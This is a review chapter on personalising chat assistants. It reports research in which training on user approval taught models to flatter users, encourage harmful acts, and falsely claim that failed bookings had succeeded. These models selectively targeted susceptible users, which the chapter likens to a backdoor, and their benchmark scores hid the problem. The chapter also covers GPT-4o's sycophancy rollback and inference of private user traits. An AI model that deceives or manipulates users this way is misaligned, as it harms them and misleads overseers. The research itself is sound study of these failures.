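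Some newer benchmarks use simulated users who volunteer less information. In *AcCoRD* (2026), which tests shopping and travel assistants, users reveal certain preferences only if the assistant asks about them directly. The user in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) never states preferences and shows them only by reacting to the assistant's behaviour. The simulated shopper in *Beyond expert users* (2026) reveals at most five features per turn, and its preferences change in response to the assistant's questions, suggestions and explanations.

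Training with such users would encourage a model to ask questions and notice reactions. But the designers choose how much the user holds back, and a user who reveals things only when asked could teach a model to ask far more questions than Tom would tolerate. Designers could make this choice more realistically by using logs such as WildChat, which record what people mention without being asked.

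## When training to please users produces flattery and manipulation

Suppose Tom finds a patch of mould on his loaf and asks a chatbot whether he can cut it off and eat the rest. He shouldn't, because mould can spread through soft bread well beyond the visible patch. But he is hungry and hopes for a yes, so if the chatbot replies that he can, he may well give it a thumbs-up.

A judge model that predicted Tom's thumbs-up would be right about what he approves of, so this isn't one of the labelling errors described earlier. Training on that label still makes the advice worse. Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they need a correction.

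### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chat model on simulated users' ratings in four settings where a user's approval could conflict with their interests.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels tempted by something harmful, such as drinking or theft | To encourage it |
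| Booking | Wants a flight or a table, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | To agree, however extreme the view |

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users for one or two turns, and another language model rated the replies from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations became good examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth became bad ones. KTO then updated the model on these examples, and the next round used new conversations.

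Harmful behaviour became common within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues had deliberately simulated users who approve of bad replies, so bad replies scored well, as expected. The model began producing them surprisingly quickly, given that it initially behaved well in most settings and explored only through random variation in its own replies. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same faults.

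### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with a drinking problem don't want a chatbot to encourage them to drink, so Williams and colleagues also ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users approved of encouragement. The model could read background notes on each user, which implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the notes didn't mention gullibility, so the model could use other differences to tell the two groups apart.

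A simplified calculation shows why this depends on inferring who the user is. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of honest advice. Honesty with everyone then earns approval 98% of the time and encouraging everyone earns it 2% of the time, so a model that can't tell users apart does best by being honest. A model that can tell them apart can earn approval every time by encouraging susceptible users and giving everyone else honest advice.

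Encouragement increases approval only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If the model starts with a 2% probability that the user is susceptible, it needs evidence that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A single remark is rarely that revealing, but three independent clues, each four times as common among susceptible users, multiply to 64. RLPA's profile reward and CURIO's curiosity rewards train models to combine such clues. A model can use the same skill to identify a user who wants a short answer about bread or one who wants permission to drink.

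Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues compare the targeted behaviour to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, in this case a kind of person.

This makes the harm hard to find with ordinary tests. The models' scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change, even when every user in training was susceptible. With 2% susceptible users, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original.

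### How far the safeguards helped

The first safeguard was to mix standard safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model safer than it was.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one with written principles and one that turned the removed conversations into bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the model could still become harmful by learning from borderline replies that had passed the filter. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage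 users from booking, for example by questioning whether they should travel in the current weather. The judge was much worse at recognising this as harmful.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers had a trained therapy model reason before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments involved small models, short conversations and no real users. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse. The argument about targeting is stronger than these limits suggest, because it depends only on a small minority of real users sometimes rewarding bad advice.

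### Real users' ratings

OpenAI had a similar problem with real ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memories of the user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory does so in general. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

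The tests before launch had the same weakness. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

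Human raters don't always prefer flattery, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far replies agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries, the shares were 15.8% and 14.3%. When people preferred the more agreeable reply, the user's claim often deserved agreement.

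The exceptions matter for systems that learn from their own users. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most similar to people rating replies in ChatGPT, because they judge replies to their own messages.

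A judge model can introduce the same bias through its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values that they had selected as likely to favour sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". They then trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when the rubrics emphasised the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The gap is modest given that the values were hand-picked, but it was still growing when training ended.

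### What a profile does to agreement

The effects of personal information can appear without further training. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

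Each model answered under three conditions: without context, with a student's conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The changes are estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
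| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may have increased sycophancy more than the facts about the student did. Personal content also doesn't explain all of the histories' effect, since unrelated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

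Jain and colleagues separately tested whether models adopt a user's political viewpoint. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how closely explanations of policies reflected their own views. Adding the history made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But they rose when a model correctly inferred the student's politics, by a quarter to half a point if the inference was very accurate. Neither test measured whether the models copied the students' style.

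*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, by Sean Kelley and Christoph Riedl, separates tone from agreement. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models randomly generated user descriptions and compared the replies with generic ones. The descriptions made the models more validating and more hesitant on both kinds of personal question tested. When users asked for advice, though, the models became more likely to challenge the user's view of the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. In a ten-round test with one model, highly personal arguments made it abandon its own position more often than generic arguments did. Personalisation didn't systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions.

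Kelley and Riedl also used Reddit dilemmas in which the user was at fault, and found no change in how much responsibility the models assigned to the user. This differs from Jain and colleagues' results with memory profiles. The two studies used different models and different prompts, since Kelley and Riedl didn't instruct the models to use the description. A model can therefore take a warmer tone without agreeing more with the user, though telling it to personalise may make increased agreement more likely.

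Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on questions written to make a model agree inappropriately with a particular persona. Putting that persona's profile directly before the question increased such agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another persona's profile made little difference. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, 57.8% of the sycophantic cases occurred with at least three quarters of the personas, and only 5.5% were specific to a few. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tailored each question to one persona, which probably explains why other profiles had little effect in their test.

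Memory systems can also store a mistake without its correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often an answer that was correct without any context changed to match the misconception. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, this happened 5.7% of the time with the full conversation in the prompt and 41.2% of the time with memories from Mem0. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

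The likely reason is that Mem0 stores what the user believes and drops the assistant's objections. In a test where the assistant had firmly disagreed, the rate on moral questions was still 42.1%, but it fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. A profile should therefore record that Tom *thinks* mouldy bread is safe once trimmed, and that the chatbot has told him it isn't.

### Keeping the facts fixed

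One reply is that personalisation can be limited to tone, format and level of detail. The model could tell Tom to throw the loaf away and give Ines a paragraph on how mould grows, but it would not tell either of them that the bread is safe.

Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, trained a model under this restriction to rewrite fact-checking explanations for different readers without changing the verdict or the facts. For each claim, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote four versions: a direct one, one organised around the evidence, one organised around the reasoning, and one in plain language. Another model checked each version's accuracy before simulated readers chose among them.

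The preference pairs came from two readers who preferred opposite versions of the same explanation, as Ines and Tom do with the replies about sourdough. Better writing can't explain both preferences, so training on these pairs favours learning about the reader over learning about general quality.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on these pairs, first with SFT and then with DPO. Finally, the model wrote new versions, simulated readers chose among those that passed the accuracy check, and the researchers ran DPO on those choices.

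| Training | Accurate rewrites | Preferred to the original explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 94.9% | 81.3% |
| SFT, then DPO on opposite preferences | 95.4% | 82.7% |
| All three stages | 93.3% | 89.8% |
| All three stages, with only the top-ranked rewrite as the preferred reply | 88.3% | 91.4% |

Personalisation reduced accuracy only slightly in the full method. But the version in the last row, which the simulated readers liked best, wrote inaccurate rewrites nearly 12% of the time, although its new training examples had all passed the accuracy check. Like Williams and colleagues' filters, checking each example didn't fully prevent the side effects of training for approval.

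Wen and colleagues also compared the same trained model's rewrites for the intended reader with its rewrites for other people, a test missing from ALOE and FSPO. They used only simulated readers, who preferred the rewrite meant for them 75% of the time over one meant for a random other reader, and 83% of the time over one for the most dissimilar reader, excluding ties and inconsistent judgements. The model had therefore learned more than a generally pleasing style.

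Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDual*, trained a model to decide whether to use the persona at all. SFT taught Qwen3-8B one way of reasoning that ignores the persona and another that draws on it. Online RL then generated equal numbers of answers in each mode. If $r$ is an answer's reward, $\mu_{\text{own}}$ the average reward in its own mode and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ the average in the other, its advantage is

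$$A=(r-\mu_{\text{own}})+(\mu_{\text{own}}-\mu_{\text{other}})=r-\mu_{\text{other}}.$$

Training therefore compares each answer with the average answer in the other mode. Suppose answers to a chemistry question are right 75% of the time without the persona and 50% with it. A correct answer then earns 0.5 if it ignores the persona and 0.25 if it uses it, so training favours ignoring it.

With an irrelevant persona in the prompt, the model answered 46.0% of factual questions correctly before training, 52.4% after SFT and 54.0% after RL, close to the 54.7% without a persona. Its accuracy at choosing the reply that suits a persona also rose, from 70.9% to 74.4% and then 77.2%. The model chose its mode less reliably in conversation. When it had answered an opening question without the persona, its choice of mode for the next question differed 15.7% of the time from its choice for that question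 alone.

Both methods were tested on questions where sycophancy is a smaller problem. Wen and colleagues kept only claims with a clear verdict, and PersonaDual was tested on factual questions with personas that were either irrelevant or helpful, never mistaken about the answer. Memory harmed GPT-5.2's moral answers far more than its scientific ones, and many requests for personal advice have no agreed answer that a model could keep the same for every user.

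Presentation is also harder to separate from substance than the reply implies. Wen and colleagues' model gives a much shorter explanation to a reader who prefers intuition to deliberation, and somebody has to decide which qualifications to leave out. Williams and colleagues' model manipulated users partly by leaving out risks. An answer to Tom can be short, but it has to include the fact that would change his mind.

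### Traits the user never mentioned

Even a well-chosen tone may depend on a guess about something private, such as the user's health, religion or income. Models can often make such guesses from ordinary conversations. In Jain and colleagues' study, students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, although many of their chats concerned coursework and everyday tasks. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes, including clinical and financial ones, from a single conversation without trick questions.

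Removing names and addresses only partly protects privacy. *Beyond PII* (2025) gives the example of a model working out someone's city from a distinctive landmark. Such inference also makes consent difficult, because people who choose not to mention an illness may not know which remarks would reveal it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes this kind of inference as central to personalisation and a privacy risk that redaction can't fully address.

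Models' guesses about users can also lead to unequal treatment. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models inferred users' race, gender, disability or income and based their replies on stereotypes. Nobody would notice this from a single conversation, because each user sees only their own reply.

Training with simulated users doesn't discourage such guesses. Simulated users have no privacy to lose, and RLPA's profile reward rewards a correct guess about family background the same way as a correct guess about a hobby. ALOE's restriction to facts the user has revealed is a better starting point, although it limits only what the reply contains and doesn't stop the model from inferring more.

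Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems not treat inferred attributes as reliable memories unless the user can check and control them. RLPA and the extended version of FSPO already write their profiles in words, so a developer could show them to the user and leave out sensitive fields. Often the system doesn't need the private fact. For example, it can ask Tom whether he wants short answers without guessing about his job or his children.
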